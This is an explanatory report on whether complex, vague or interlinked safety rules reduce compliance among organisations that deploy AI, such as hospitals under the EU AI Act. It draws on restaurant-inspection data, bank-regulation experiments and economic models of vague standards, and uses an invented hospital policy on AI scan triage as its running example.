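# How the complexity of rules affects whether organisations that deploy AI follow safety requirements

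## What must an organisation that deploys AI do, and what makes its rules complex?

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems that other companies built. Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies have written safety requirements for these organisations, and many of the organisations add their own policies. The requirements are meant to prevent particular harms, such as a missed diagnosis or the unfair rejection of a job applicant, but they can only do so if people follow them. A common complaint is that long, interlinked or vague rulebooks make this harder. An organisation under such a rulebook may put effort into things that no rule requires while failing to apply one of the rules. Whether complexity has these effects is an empirical question, and answering it first requires distinguishing the several things people mean by "complex".

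### Deployers and providers

The word "deployer" comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. So a company that sells scan-reading software is a provider, the hospital that buys it is a deployer, and a patient at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is neither.

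"Deployer" replaced "user" between an earlier version of the AI Act and the final text (Yesiltuna, 2026), but usage still varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for the firms in the middle of the supply chain that adapt a model to a particular use, and "user" for the organisation at the end, such as a bank or hospital. The Act's sense of "deployer" is more useful for studying compliance because it refers to the organisation whose own staff have to follow the rules.

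Developers and deployers tend to know different things about an AI system. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limitations and known failure modes of their models but don't know how customers will use them. The deployer understands its own use best but may never have heard of a failure mode that someone earlier in the supply chain found. Many rules for deployers therefore depend on documents that only the provider can supply.

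Under Article 25 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for AI in uses where failure could seriously affect health, safety or rights.) Somebody in the organisation has to judge whether any of this has happened. This is a scope decision, meaning a decision about whether a requirement applies to a given AI system. It comes before every other step, so an organisation that gets it wrong may never read the rules that apply to it.

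### Where requirements come from, and what they are for

A requirement is a written demand on a deployer, whether from a law, a regulator's guidance, a standard or an internal policy. For example, NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists two safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers, and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy and use the product, such as hospitals. Both are legally required, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The NHS's consultation on improving them ran until September 2026.

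American hospitals also have guidance on responsible AI use from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body. The guidance isn't binding, as National Law Review notes, but it recommends that each organisation adopt a formal AI policy. A hospital that does so then has internal rules that bind its staff. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use, so those instructions can also be a source of requirements.

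A control is an action or technical measure that prevents or limits a harm, and a requirement may or may not result in one. The US standards body NIST draws this distinction in its catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, where requirements are obligations on an organisation and controls are the safeguards it selects and implements to meet them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies required to arrange human oversight of an AI system often offer an organisational chart as evidence. A chart does not itself prevent or limit harm. IAPP says better evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

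Controls also differ in importance. An essential control is one whose failure would by itself make serious harm much more likely. Essential controls don't necessarily take up the most space in a rulebook or appear near the front.

### Four things "complex" can mean

In the simplest sense, rules are complex when there are many of them. Appermont (2025) explains in *A conceptual framework on legal complexity* that having more rules makes it harder to find the one that applies, and more likely that several apply at once or conflict. His examples come mainly from Belgian company law.

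A single rule can also be complex. Its components are the separate parts that must all be met, so an organisation that meets three out of four has still broken the rule. Its connections make compliance with it depend on compliance with other rules. Both terms come from a study of restaurant inspections that Vanderbilt University's *Why some rules are meant to be broken* (2019) summarises. The English hospital standards contain a connection, because NHS England tells adopters to make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129. A hospital can therefore fall short of its own standard because the developer has not complied with DCB0129.

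The number of connections between rules can grow much faster than the number of rules. A rulebook of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 60 rules make 1,770 pairs and 120 rules make 7,140. These figures are upper limits on the number of connections, because most pairs in a real rulebook are unrelated. But a drafter who adds one rule may add several connections without noticing.

Finally, a rule can be vague, so that a reader can find it, read all of it and still not know what it requires in their case. Driesen (2015), in *Complexity and Simplicity in Law*, uses parking signs to distinguish vagueness from the other meanings of complexity. A flat ban on parking is simple. A rule that allows parking on alternate days, with the change at 6 p.m., has more conditions, but a driver can be unsure of it for only a minute or two each day. A sign that permits parking "when reasonable" is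 as short as the ban, but the driver has to work out alone how close to the junction is too close and when the snow plough might come.

Driesen concludes that uncertainty and complexity are better treated as separate concepts, while Appermont counts vagueness as one of eight ingredients of complexity. Both describe a trade-off in which fewer conditions can mean more doubt, and that trade-off matters more than the choice of label. In one of Driesen's examples, the city adds free parking on Thursdays to the alternate-day rule. Each rule is clear, but on some Thursdays they conflict. Adding a phrase that says the Thursday rule prevails makes the text longer but removes the uncertainty.

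Complexity in these senses is different from burden. A law that made taxpayers keep a receipt for every deduction would be easy to understand but tedious to obey, a problem Driesen calls compliance complexity. When a deployer complains that rules are complex, the rules may be clear but take a lot of work to follow, and redrafting them won't help much.

### Why page counts mislead

In public debate, people usually measure the complexity of rules by counting pages. According to Appermont, a Belgian business federation complained that companies had to absorb 5,422 pages of new EU law between 2017 and 2022. Page counts are easy to produce, but they are a poor measure of complexity in any of its four meanings.

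Page count doesn't show how many rules a text contains, because rules vary so much in length. One article of the Belgian companies code, on transactions between related parties, runs to almost 1,500 words. Page count is also a poor guide to the number of components, since a long passage may hold many separate duties or one duty with a long explanation. Connections between rules take up little space. The Belgian article that caps directors' liability refers to fourteen other articles across five codes, and a reader has to look up all of them. Page count can even fall as vagueness rises. Belgian directors must "properly perform" their tasks, which is a short but very vague rule. A text that spelled out proper performance for every situation would be enormous, and Appermont doubts that anyone would call it simpler.

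Length also doesn't account for who has to read the text. A long regulation that applies only to a few specialist firms may cause difficulty for almost nobody. Researchers who borrow methods from computer science measure structure, wording and cross-references directly. This is better than measuring length, though Appermont doubts that numbers alone can fully capture complexity.

### Precise rules and broad standards

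Lawyers have a standard pair of terms for the two ends of the scale of vagueness. A precise rule settles in advance what counts as compliance. A broad standard states an aim or a quality and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. The article on deployers' duties in the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, has both. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and anyone with a calendar can check that. They must also give human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and reasonable managers could disagree about whether a two-hour course is enough. (These duties apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.)

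A single sentence often combines a precise requirement with one that needs judgement. For example, deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A deployer that deletes its logs after seven months has clearly met the minimum, but still has to argue that seven months was appropriate.

### An invented example: the hospital and its 60 clauses

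An imaginary hospital uses AI software to rank scans by urgency. Scans that the software marks urgent go to a radiologist at once, and the rest wait. The hospital's AI policy has 60 clauses, one of which reads, "a named radiologist reviews every scan marked non-urgent within 24 hours, in line with the staffing, logging and incident policies".

The clause is 20 words long, about two lines of print. On a reasonable count it has four components and three connections.

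| Part of the clause | Type | One way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital names the reviewer | Component | The task falls to "whoever is on duty" |
| The reviewer is a radiologist | Component | A junior doctor from another department steps in |
| The review covers every scan marked non-urgent | Component | Staff check a sample |
| The review happens within 24 hours | Component | Friday's scans wait until Monday |
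| Staffing policy | Connection | The rota has no radiologist on Sundays |
| Logging policy | Connection | The logs omit the software's label, so nobody can list the scans that need review |
| Incident policy | Connection | The reviewer corrects a missed bleed and files no report |

Someone else might merge the first two rows and count three components. Either count is fine as long as the same person counts every clause the same way.

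The table covers only the connections that the clause names. If the provider changes the point at which its software marks a scan urgent, the number of non-urgent scans may double overnight, and meeting the 24-hour limit then depends on a release note that the clause doesn't mention. Unstated links like this one are the hardest for a reader, as Appermont points out for law in general. The clause is fairly precise, but parts of it are still vague. "Reviews" could mean a full reading or a glance, and the 24 hours could start with the scan or with the software's label.

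The clause concerns an essential control, a human check of the scans that the software has moved down the queue. If the software mistakes a slow brain bleed for a routine case, this check prevents a long wait for the patient. Another clause of the same policy, such as one on the template for the quarterly AI report, supports no comparable control, yet each counts as one clause out of 60.

### Doing too much and not applying

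Over-compliance means doing more than a rule requires. It is defensive when the aim is to avoid blame or penalties rather than to reduce harm. Suppose the hospital takes 200 scans a day and the software marks 150 of them non-urgent, so the clause requires 150 reviews. After a lawsuit at a neighbouring hospital, the head of radiology orders two radiologists to read each of these scans, so that no one person can be blamed for a miss. The radiologists who read the 50 urgent scans must now also do 300 readings of non-urgent ones, and a patient with a stroke waits longer. The second readings may catch some errors, so patients could be better or worse off overall, but the head of radiology never weighed this. If the order had been a response to an audit showing that single readers miss too many bleeds, it would still be over-compliance, but it would not be defensive and might well be right.

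Non-application means that an organisation does not carry out a requirement that is in force, through ignorance, choice or a decision that it does not apply. A night-shift radiologist may never have read as far as this clause. A department may know the clause and skip the reviews in a busy week. Or a manager may classify the software as a scheduling tool and conclude that the AI policy doesn't cover it, a scope decision that removes all 60 clauses at once. In each case, the scan showing the slow bleed stays in the queue unreviewed.

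How much harm follows depends on which clause goes unapplied. Some clauses are safety clutter, meaning procedures, documents and roles kept in the name of safety that do not make the work safer. Suppose the policy requires radiologists to sign a weekly statement that they have read it. A radiologist who signs every week does exactly what the policy requires, but no scan gets read any sooner. Forgetting to sign is a breach that harms no patient, yet it would count the same as an unread scan in a tally of breaches. Radiologists must also fit signatures and second readings into the same working day as the review that catches the bleed.

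## Are complex rules broken more often?

Restaurants break complex food safety rules more often than simple ones, and students applying bank rules make more mistakes when there are more rules. These are the most direct findings on whether complexity lowers compliance. In other studies, though, people seem to cope better with complicated rules when they accept the reason for them, and they follow written rules more readily than unwritten ones.

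### Breaches in restaurant kitchens

David Lehman, Bruce Cooil and Rangaraj Ramanujam published the restaurant study in the *Journal of Management* in 2019. According to Vanderbilt University, where Cooil and Ramanujam teach, almost all earlier research on rule-breaking looked for causes in the organisations. Lehman and colleagues looked for causes in the rules, asking why the same restaurants break some of them more than others.

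The study used inspection records from Santa Monica, California, for the three years from July 2007. Every restaurant there had to follow the same 86 food safety rules. Inspectors arrived unannounced about every four months, marked each applicable rule as met or broken, and subtracted up to six points per breach from a score of 100. The score determined the letter grade that the restaurant had to display near its front door, so owners had good reason to comply. The records cover 1,011 inspections of 289 restaurants and contain 81,266 observations, each showing whether a restaurant met one rule at one inspection. Inspectors found an average of 4.8 breaches per visit, about 6% of the rules they checked.

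The researchers took their two measures of complexity from the county's inspection guide. The guide lists the sections of the state food code that make up each rule, which they counted as components. It also lists any other rules whose breach could cause a breach of that rule, which they counted as connections. The rule on clean food-contact surfaces had four components and five connections. Inspectors marked it as broken 12.9% of the time, about twice the average.

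To see whether that pattern held across all the rules, Lehman and colleagues used logistic regression. This statistical method estimates how each feature of a rule changes the odds of a breach when the other measured features stay the same. In outline, their model was:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*K* + *b*₃*CK* + controls

Here *p* is the chance of a breach, *C* the number of components and *K* the number of connections. The term *CK* tests whether components and connections make each other's effect worse. In the model without that term, *b*₁ was 0.08 and *b*₂ was 0.36. Each extra component therefore multiplied the odds of a breach by about 1.08 and each extra connection by about 1.43, so one connection had roughly the effect of four or five components.

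The study controlled for some other possible explanations. Restaurants broke rules with heavier penalties less often, so the model included penalty size. It also accounted for differences between restaurants and between the 25 inspectors, some of whom may have been stricter than others. It grouped the rules by type of health risk and included each restaurant's earlier record on each rule. The results stayed largely the same when the researchers added each rule's word count, so long wording doesn't explain why restaurants broke the complex rules more often.

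The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance of a breach when a rule's complexity rises from the lower to the upper quartile.

| Change in the rule | If the restaurant met it last time | If the restaurant broke it last time |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 components | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| From 0 to 1 connection | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Both changes | +3.4 | +0.9 |

For a rule that the restaurant had met at the previous inspection, both changes together raised the chance of a breach by 78%, which implies an increase from about 4.3% to 7.7%. Cooil calls the combined effect "super-additive", meaning larger than the sum of the two separate effects. The first two figures in the column nearly add up to the third only because the researchers calculated each with the other feature at its average, so both already include some of the combined effect.

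### Why connected rules stay broken

A breach at one inspection more than doubled the chance that the restaurant would break the same rule at the next. Connections made this repetition more likely, but components did not. Vanderbilt University also reports that components made restaurants more likely to correct a breach, but the evidence is weak, because a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven if components had no effect.

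Lehman and colleagues had expected both kinds of complexity to hinder repair, because people tend to look for the cause of a fault close to where it appears. When a rule is connected to others, the cause of a breach may be a failure to follow one of those other rules. Suppose an auditor tells the imaginary hospital from the previous section that some non-urgent scans went unread for more than 24 hours. The head of radiology reminds the radiologists of the deadline. But the cause is that the logs omit the software's label, so nobody can list the scans that need review, and the next audit finds the same breach. A missing component is easier to spot. If the clause requires a radiologist and the reviewer is not one, anyone who rereads the clause can see what went wrong.

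This explanation is plausible, but the researchers saw only inspection results, not what happened in the kitchens between visits. They also suggest that linked routines may be harder to change, or that a rule with many parts attracts more attention once someone has broken it.

### Could something else explain the restaurant results?

Because complexity was not randomly assigned to the restaurant rules, the difficulty of the tasks may explain the breaches. A rule may have many components because the task it covers is difficult. Kitchen staff use knives and cutting boards all day, for example, and would find it hard to keep them clean however short the rule was. Grouping rules by health risk only partly solves this problem, because two rules in the same group can still differ greatly in difficulty. If the task causes the breaches, redrafting the rule will prevent few of them.

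The 81,266 observations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The rules did not change during the study, so there were at most 86 combinations of components and connections to compare. If a few heavily connected rules happened to be hard to follow for some other reason, that reason would have skewed the results at every inspection.

Rules with more components are broken more often partly because they offer more ways to fail. A restaurant breaks a rule if it fails on any one component, so longer rules would be broken more often even if staff did every task equally well. If each component had an independent 4% chance of failure, a restaurant would break a one-component rule 4% of the time and a three-component rule about 11.5% of the time. The actual increase, 1.2 points, was much smaller. So the results don't show that cooks do a given task worse when it belongs to a longer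 rule, and splitting a three-part rule into three rules would not by itself prevent any of the failures. Connections have a similar built-in effect, because the guide lists a connection only where breaking one rule could cause a breach of another.

Some breaches are also easier to detect than others. An inspector can see a dirty counter at once, but has to be present at the right moment to see undercooked chicken leave the kitchen. Adjusting for strict and lenient inspectors does not remove this problem, because some breaches are easier for every inspector to see. A rule with four components also gives the inspector four things to find. If complex rules tend to concern visible things, some of the extra breaches recorded may be due to easier detection rather than more frequent rule-breaking. The study counts what inspectors recorded, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what restaurants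 did.

### Counting the rules in bank regulation

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose the rules and already know the right answers. *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (Colliard and Georg, 2022) provides a basis for such an experiment by treating a regulation as an algorithm, a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result. The input is a bank, and the result is a decision about it, such as how much capital it needs.

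Colliard and Georg use the example of Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital. Each of a bank's assets receives a risk weight, with riskier assets counting for more, and the bank's capital must be at least 8% of the weighted total. One rule is, in effect, that if an asset is a claim, and the issuer is a bank, and the issuer's country belongs to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), then the risk weight is 20%. Colliard and Georg sort the terms of such a rule by function.

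| Kind of term | Terms in the example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and values | asset class, claim, issuer, bank, issuer's country, OECD, risk weight, 20% | 8 |
| Logical steps | if, and, and, then | 4 |
| Comparisons | three tests of whether one thing equals another | 3 |
| Binding instruction | the one that sets the weight | 1 |

The last column adds up to a length of 16 terms. Length depends on the drafting, since a wordier author could use more terms for the same rule. The number of binding instructions (roughly the number of rules) and the number of different concepts depend much less on wording. Colliard and Georg expected these two counts to capture the complexity of what a regulation demands, however it is worded. The counts do not capture vagueness, because "adequate" would count as one term, just as "20%" would.

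Colliard and Georg (2023), in a revised version of *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, then tested the counts on master's students in finance at HEC Paris, a business school. The students had already taken a course on financial regulation. A computer program generated random regulations in the style of Basel I, and the researchers removed contradictions and ambiguities by hand, which left 38 regulations. Each student had to apply one of these regulations to the balance sheet of an invented bank and calculate its risk-weighted assets. After a practice round with feedback, the students did this nine times with regulations drawn at random. Each correct answer earned a third of a point towards their course grade. The final sample had 118 students and 1,062 answers.

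The average regulation produced 68.6% correct answers, with a range of 37.5% to 100%. Longer regulations led to more mistakes, but length had no clear effect after accounting for the number of rules. At a given length, one extra rule lowered the chance of a correct answer from 68.6% to 53.8%. The number of concepts mattered more for speed, with one extra concept raising the average time for a correct answer from 132 to 145 seconds. The regulations that are easiest to apply correctly are therefore not necessarily the quickest to apply.

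The drop of nearly 15 points per rule applies only to regulations with close to the average of about five rules. If the drop continued at that rate, the share of correct answers would fall below zero after five more rules, so it can't be used to predict what happens with a hospital policy of 60 clauses. The researchers also did not vary the number of rules independently. In their 38 regulations, those with more rules tended to have more concepts and words, which makes the separate effects harder to estimate.

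The students' mistakes are also only one kind of breach. The students had a single task, the complete text on the screen and a reason to try. They couldn't forget that a rule existed, decide that it didn't apply or skip it to save time, as a radiologist on a busy night shift might. The experiment is good evidence that people who want to follow the rules make more errors when there are more rules. Colliard and Georg recommend repeating it with real draft regulations, and with bankers, lawyers and regulators in place of students.

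### What the extra rules cost, and what they buy

According to Georg and Colliard (2024), in slides also titled *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, Basel I ran to 30 pages and its second successor, Basel III, to 616. HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren't Necessarily More Complex* (2026) describes the published version of their research, which compared their own measures of each regulation with a survey in which the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, asked banks which rules cost them most. The number of rules accounted for 89% of the differences in cost, and length for almost none. Cutting words while keeping every obligation would therefore save banks very little.

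Large and medium-sized banks were more sensitive to the number of rules, while small banks were more sensitive to the number of concepts. HEC Paris suggests that this is because small banks are often exempt from many reporting duties but still have to work out what the rules mean. The same could easily happen to a small employer that uses one AI tool. An exemption would spare it the later work, but it would first have to understand the terms well enough to decide whether the rules apply to it.

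These results concern cost, and the survey did not measure whether banks skipped expensive rules. High cost makes skipping a rule more tempting, but a bank may also spend heavily on a complicated rule and comply perfectly.

Extra rules also let a regulator match requirements more closely to risks. In a simple model by Colliard and Georg, the regulator divides bank assets into categories and sets a capital level for each. Every extra category adds two concepts, a boundary and a capital level. It also brings the capital that banks must hold closer to the risks they take, which raises the potential benefit of the regulation, but people misapply the regulation more often. The right number of categories depends on how harmful mistakes are compared with a poor match to the risk. For the hospital, a separate deadline for each type of scan could suit patients better than a single 24-hour limit, provided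 staff can remember which deadline applies.

### When people accept the complexity

Firms under the same complicated regulation don't all comply equally well. *Firms' Compliance with Complex Regulations* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2016) covers 602 financial intermediaries in the Netherlands, all subject to technical, extensive and frequently changing rules. It uses official, anonymised data on how many violations each firm had committed, and a measure of whether the firm thought the complexity was fair or felt that the rules created unnecessary difficulties.

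Firms that saw the complexity as fair had fewer violations, and the statistical analysis linked the two through knowledge of the rules. The researchers argue that a firm which accepts the need for complicated rules makes the effort to learn them, and then finds them easier to follow. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the reverse. A firm that knows the rules well may find them less of a nuisance and therefore call them fair, or a firm with many violations may have come to resent the regulator and therefore call the rules unfair. The study also had no comparison group under simple rules, so it cannot show how many violations the complexity itself caused.

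A laboratory experiment shows cause and effect more clearly, although it studied individuals, not firms. In *Complexity and Distributive Fairness Interact in Affecting Compliance Behavior* (2019), Bellemare, Deversi and Englmaier asked participants to file tax returns under simpler or more complex conditions. They used Quebec's tax forms, according to their 2019 slides, *Complexité de la fiscalité et évasion fiscale*. The tax went to a charity that was either morally justified or morally dubious.

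Complexity significantly increased non-compliance when the money appeared wasted, but had little effect when it went to the justified charity. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that honest mistakes are part of the reason. Most of the filing errors did not look calculated, but they made it harder to tell whether someone who paid too little had cheated or was just confused, which gives people who would rather not pay an excuse.

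For a deployer, this would mean that a complicated clause is most likely to be broken when staff also think it is pointless. A radiologist who knows that the 24-hour review catches missed bleeds has a reason to work out what the clause requires. The same radiologist may quickly give up on an equally complicated clause about the template for the quarterly AI report, and can truthfully say afterwards that the instructions were confusing. This difference could help the hospital, since the report matters less than the review. But staff may not know which clauses protect patients, and they get few clues from 60 clauses in the same typeface. Neither study tested anything like this in a workplace, so the prediction still needs evidence.

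### Written and unwritten rules

*Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on whether people follow a rule more when it is in writing. It gives organisations a reason to be careful about writing less down and relying on shared understanding, even if complexity leads to breaches.

In the first experiment, 74 students of public administration imagined themselves as supervisors of an employee with too many unexcused absences. A rule required them to suspend the employee for a week. When the rule was in writing, 68% said they would follow it, compared with 36% when it was unwritten. In the second experiment, 150 public works managers considered a similar rule about late arrivals, and the scenarios also varied in whether the organisation applied the rule consistently. The table shows the share who said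 they would follow it.

| | Applied inconsistently | Applied consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

Borry and colleagues think that writing a rule down draws attention to it and makes it look legitimate, while applying it consistently lets people see that their peers follow it too. They also surveyed staff at two local governments in the American South-East, with 713 usable replies. Employees who reported that more of their workplace's rules were written and consistently applied had more favourable attitudes to following rules. The link was modest. These two features, together with gender, supervisory status and employer, explained less than 9% of the variation in attitudes.

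This doesn't contradict the findings on restaurants and banks. The experiments compared a written rule with an unwritten one, and both were a single short instruction. Nobody had to follow 60 written rules, or one that depended on five others. The experiments also measured what people said they would do in an imagined case, and saying you would suspend a colleague is easier than doing it. The results do suggest that deleting a written rule can backfire if people are still expected to follow it. Borry and colleagues raise this possibility for governments that try to cut their internal rules, since a rule removed from the manual may survive as an unwritten one. If the hospital removed its 24-hour clause but still expected radiologists to "keep an eye on" non-urgent scans, the policy would be shorter, but new staff might never learn of the expectation.

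A long rulebook may also do harm by making enforcement less consistent. A manager with 60 clauses to enforce will probably enforce some of them only now and then. In the second experiment, applying a written rule inconsistently lowered the share of people willing to follow it from 97% to 81%. None of these researchers tested whether longer rulebooks are enforced less consistently, but it would be surprising if they were not.

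### Kitchens, banks and AI systems

None of the five lines of research concerns AI. Researchers have separately tested AI models on long lists of rules, but those tests measure how well a model follows instructions, not how well an organisation complies with the law. Applying the five lines of research to organisations that deploy AI relies on an analogy that is closer in some respects than in others.

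The findings on limited attention should also apply to organisations that deploy AI, because hospital staff and compliance officers have no more attention than cooks or finance students, and their other work competes for it in the same way. Connections between rules may be a bigger problem for deployers than they were for restaurants. All the connections in the Santa Monica guide were between rules that the same restaurant had to follow, so the owner could in principle fix the cause of any breach. A hospital that depends on the developer's compliance with a separate standard can't fix the developer's breach, and may not even be able to find out what went wrong.

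The way inspectors establish a breach differs more. A health inspector can judge a cutting board by looking at it, and most people would agree with the judgement. Lehman and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in highly technical settings where officials must rely on the organisation's own experts, or where people disagree about what counts as compliance. Both conditions are common with AI. For example, people can disagree about whether a reviewer has enough training to oversee a system that ranks scans, and those best placed to judge often work for the hospital. Inspectors might therefore record fewer breaches of a vague or complicated rule than of a clear one, simply because nobody can prove that the rule was broken.

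Inspection records also leave out over-compliance, which economists predict when rules are unclear. A kitchen that scrubs its counters twice as often as the code requires gets the same mark as one that does just enough. The restaurant study therefore can't show whether owners neglected some rules because they were putting too much effort into others.

The studies also don't test how well people decide which rules apply, because every restaurant in Santa Monica knew that the food code applied to it and every student knew which regulation to use. A deployer often has to make that decision first, and complexity may do the most damage by making it harder. If a hospital wrongly decides that its AI policy doesn't cover the scan-ranking software, its records will show no breaches of that policy.

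## Why can one rulebook produce both over-compliance and neglect?

Two theories could explain why an organisation does too much under one rule while neglecting another. The first is that the organisation doesn't know how strictly an enforcer will read a vague rule, so it either does far more than the rule requires or gives up on it. The second is that staff have limited time and patience for rules, and spend them on the tasks that somebody is likely to check.

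### When nobody knows where the line is

Under a vague legal standard, a firm has to decide how careful to be before a court or inspector decides what the standard means. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) asked what a firm that cares only about profit would do. They found that vagueness gives the firm less reason to take care, because it might escape punishment even if it does too little, but also more reason, because extra care improves its chance of being found compliant. Earlier economic models of deterrence typically left out the second effect.

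The simplest case has a fixed penalty. Calfee and Craswell measure harmful activity, but the logic is easier to follow in terms of effort. A firm that spends *x* on compliance has an expected cost of

*x* + *K*(1 − *F*(*x*))

and chooses the *x* that makes this total smallest. *F*(*x*) is the chance that *x* will satisfy the enforcer, and *K* is the chance of being checked multiplied by the penalty.

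Suppose the imaginary hospital has to give "necessary training" to the staff who oversee its scan-ranking software. Its best guess is that an inspector will expect €50,000 of training a year, and the amounts the inspector might expect follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that figure. The standard deviation is €10,000 if the rule is vague and €1,000 if it is clear. Under the vague rule, there is about a one-in-three chance that the inspector's figure is below €40,000 or above €60,000. The penalty is €2 million, and the chance of a check is 10%, 3% or 1%.

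| Chance of a check | *K* | Spending if the rule is vague | Spending if the rule is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €200,000 | about €70,000 | about €53,000 |
| 3% | €60,000 | nothing | about €53,000 |
| 1% | €20,000 | nothing | nothing |

If the rule is vague and the chance of a check is 10%, spending exactly €50,000 gives the hospital an even chance of falling short and an expected total cost of €150,000. At €60,000, another €1,000 of training lowers the chance of falling short by about 2.3 percentage points, which is worth about €4,600. Further spending stops paying for itself at about €70,000, where the expected total cost is about €75,000. The hospital therefore over-complies by €20,000, purely to protect itself.

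With a 3% chance of a check, the cheapest serious attempt to comply costs about €69,000: €63,000 for training and nearly €6,000 in remaining expected penalties. Ignoring the rule costs €60,000, so the hospital ignores it. If the rule is clear, complying costs only about €53,000 in total, so the hospital complies. With a 1% chance of a check, ignoring the rule costs €20,000 and meeting even a perfectly clear rule would cost €50,000, so better drafting would not change the hospital's decision.

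One rulebook can therefore produce both over-compliance and neglect, even if every clause is equally vague, when enforcers check some clauses more often than others or punish breaches of them more heavily. The organisation's calculation doesn't include how much harm a clause prevents. If inspectors always ask for the quarterly AI report and seldom ask about unread scans, a hospital that reasons this way will produce an excessively detailed report and leave the scans in the queue.

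Raising the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. Under the vague rule, the hospital spends nothing until the penalty, *K*, reaches about €70,000, and then its spending jumps to about €64,000. No penalty makes it spend close to the right amount, €50,000, so a regulator that responds to neglect with bigger fines may turn it into over-compliance. Clarifying the rule lowers the penalty at which compliance becomes worthwhile from about €70,000 to about €53,000 and removes most of the excess spending.

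The hospital might even prefer a stricter rule if it were clear. A clear standard of €70,000 would cost it about €73,000 in total, slightly less than the vague standard centred on €50,000. Baker and Raskolnikov argue more generally, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, that a firm gains little by adjusting to extra uncertainty but loses a lot from the greater risk of a regulator's disapproval. They therefore find it unsurprising that large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity and accept less favourable rules to get it.

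### Penalties that jump at the line

Over-compliance depends heavily on what happens to a firm that only just falls short. Calfee and Craswell use the example of a railway whose sparks might set fire to neighbouring fields. Let *r* be the level of risk the railway creates, *L*(*r*) the expected damage, and *p*(*r*) the chance that a court finds the risk too high. Suppose that a railway found at fault pays for all the damage. At the level of risk that is best for society, *r*\*, its incentive to take more risk is

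(1 − *p*(*r*\*)) × *L*′(*r*\*) − *p*′(*r*\*) × *L*(*r*\*)

where the dash means the rate of increase as risk rises. The first part is the extra damage that the railway expects to escape paying for. The second is the rise in its chance of having to pay for everything. If the second part is larger, the railway is too careful, and if the first part is larger, it isn't careful enough.

The second part disappears if the railway pays only for the damage beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused. Falling just short of the legal standard then costs it almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that in this case vagueness leads only to too little care. The hospital, by contrast, pays the full €2 million whether its training budget is short by €1,000 or €50,000.

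When standards are vague and offenders pay for all the damage, Calfee and Craswell find that the penalty multiplier economists have long recommended is too high, and that the best multiplier can be below one. The recommended multiplier is one divided by the chance of punishment, so an offender with a 10% chance of being caught pays ten times the harm. An enforcer's errors also don't cancel out when they are equally likely in both directions. In the table above, the hospital's guess is right on average, but the hospital still spends €20,000 too much or €50,000 too little.

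Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm is indifferent to risk as such. A dislike of risk would strengthen its incentive to over-comply under the full-damage rule. Such a dislike probably influences many compliance decisions, since a manager who could lose their job over one penalty may want a wider margin than the organisation's finances justify. Banks that report harmless transactions to protect themselves may be reasoning the same way.

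### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The model predicts that as vagueness grows, effort first rises and then falls to zero. With a 10% chance of a check, raising the standard deviation from €10,000 to €30,000 increases the hospital's spending from about €70,000 to about €92,000. At a standard deviation of €80,000, the hospital spends nothing, because the inspector's figure varies so widely that no extra €1,000 of training improves the odds enough to cover its cost.

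Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found this pattern in a laboratory experiment that varied how unpredictable a legal threshold was. Slight unpredictability made participants more cautious than the efficient standard required, and greater unpredictability made them less cautious. Even the smallest amount of unpredictability also made individual choices erratic, whereas the model predicts that firms in the same position will all choose the same effort. In a real industry, some deployers might over-comply with a slightly vague requirement while others in the same position ignore it.

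The model's use of a single number for *K* looks weaker, because it assumes that doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of a check. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) ran a laboratory game in which some participants could take money and others could punish them. The expected chance of punishment strongly influenced the potential takers, but the size of the penalty did not. If deployers respond similarly, the hospital would react more to frequent inspections with modest fines than to rare inspections with large ones, even if *K* were the same.

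The size of the penalty may also affect the chance of punishment. In a similar experiment, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found that participants acting as judges were less likely to punish when fines and uncertainty were both high. Participants were far more concerned about punishing an innocent person than about letting a guilty one go. The evidence is mixed, since Baumann and Friehe found no effect of the penalty on the chance of punishment. If Feess and colleagues are right, a large fine attached to a vague requirement could deter less than its size suggests.

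### The compliance budget

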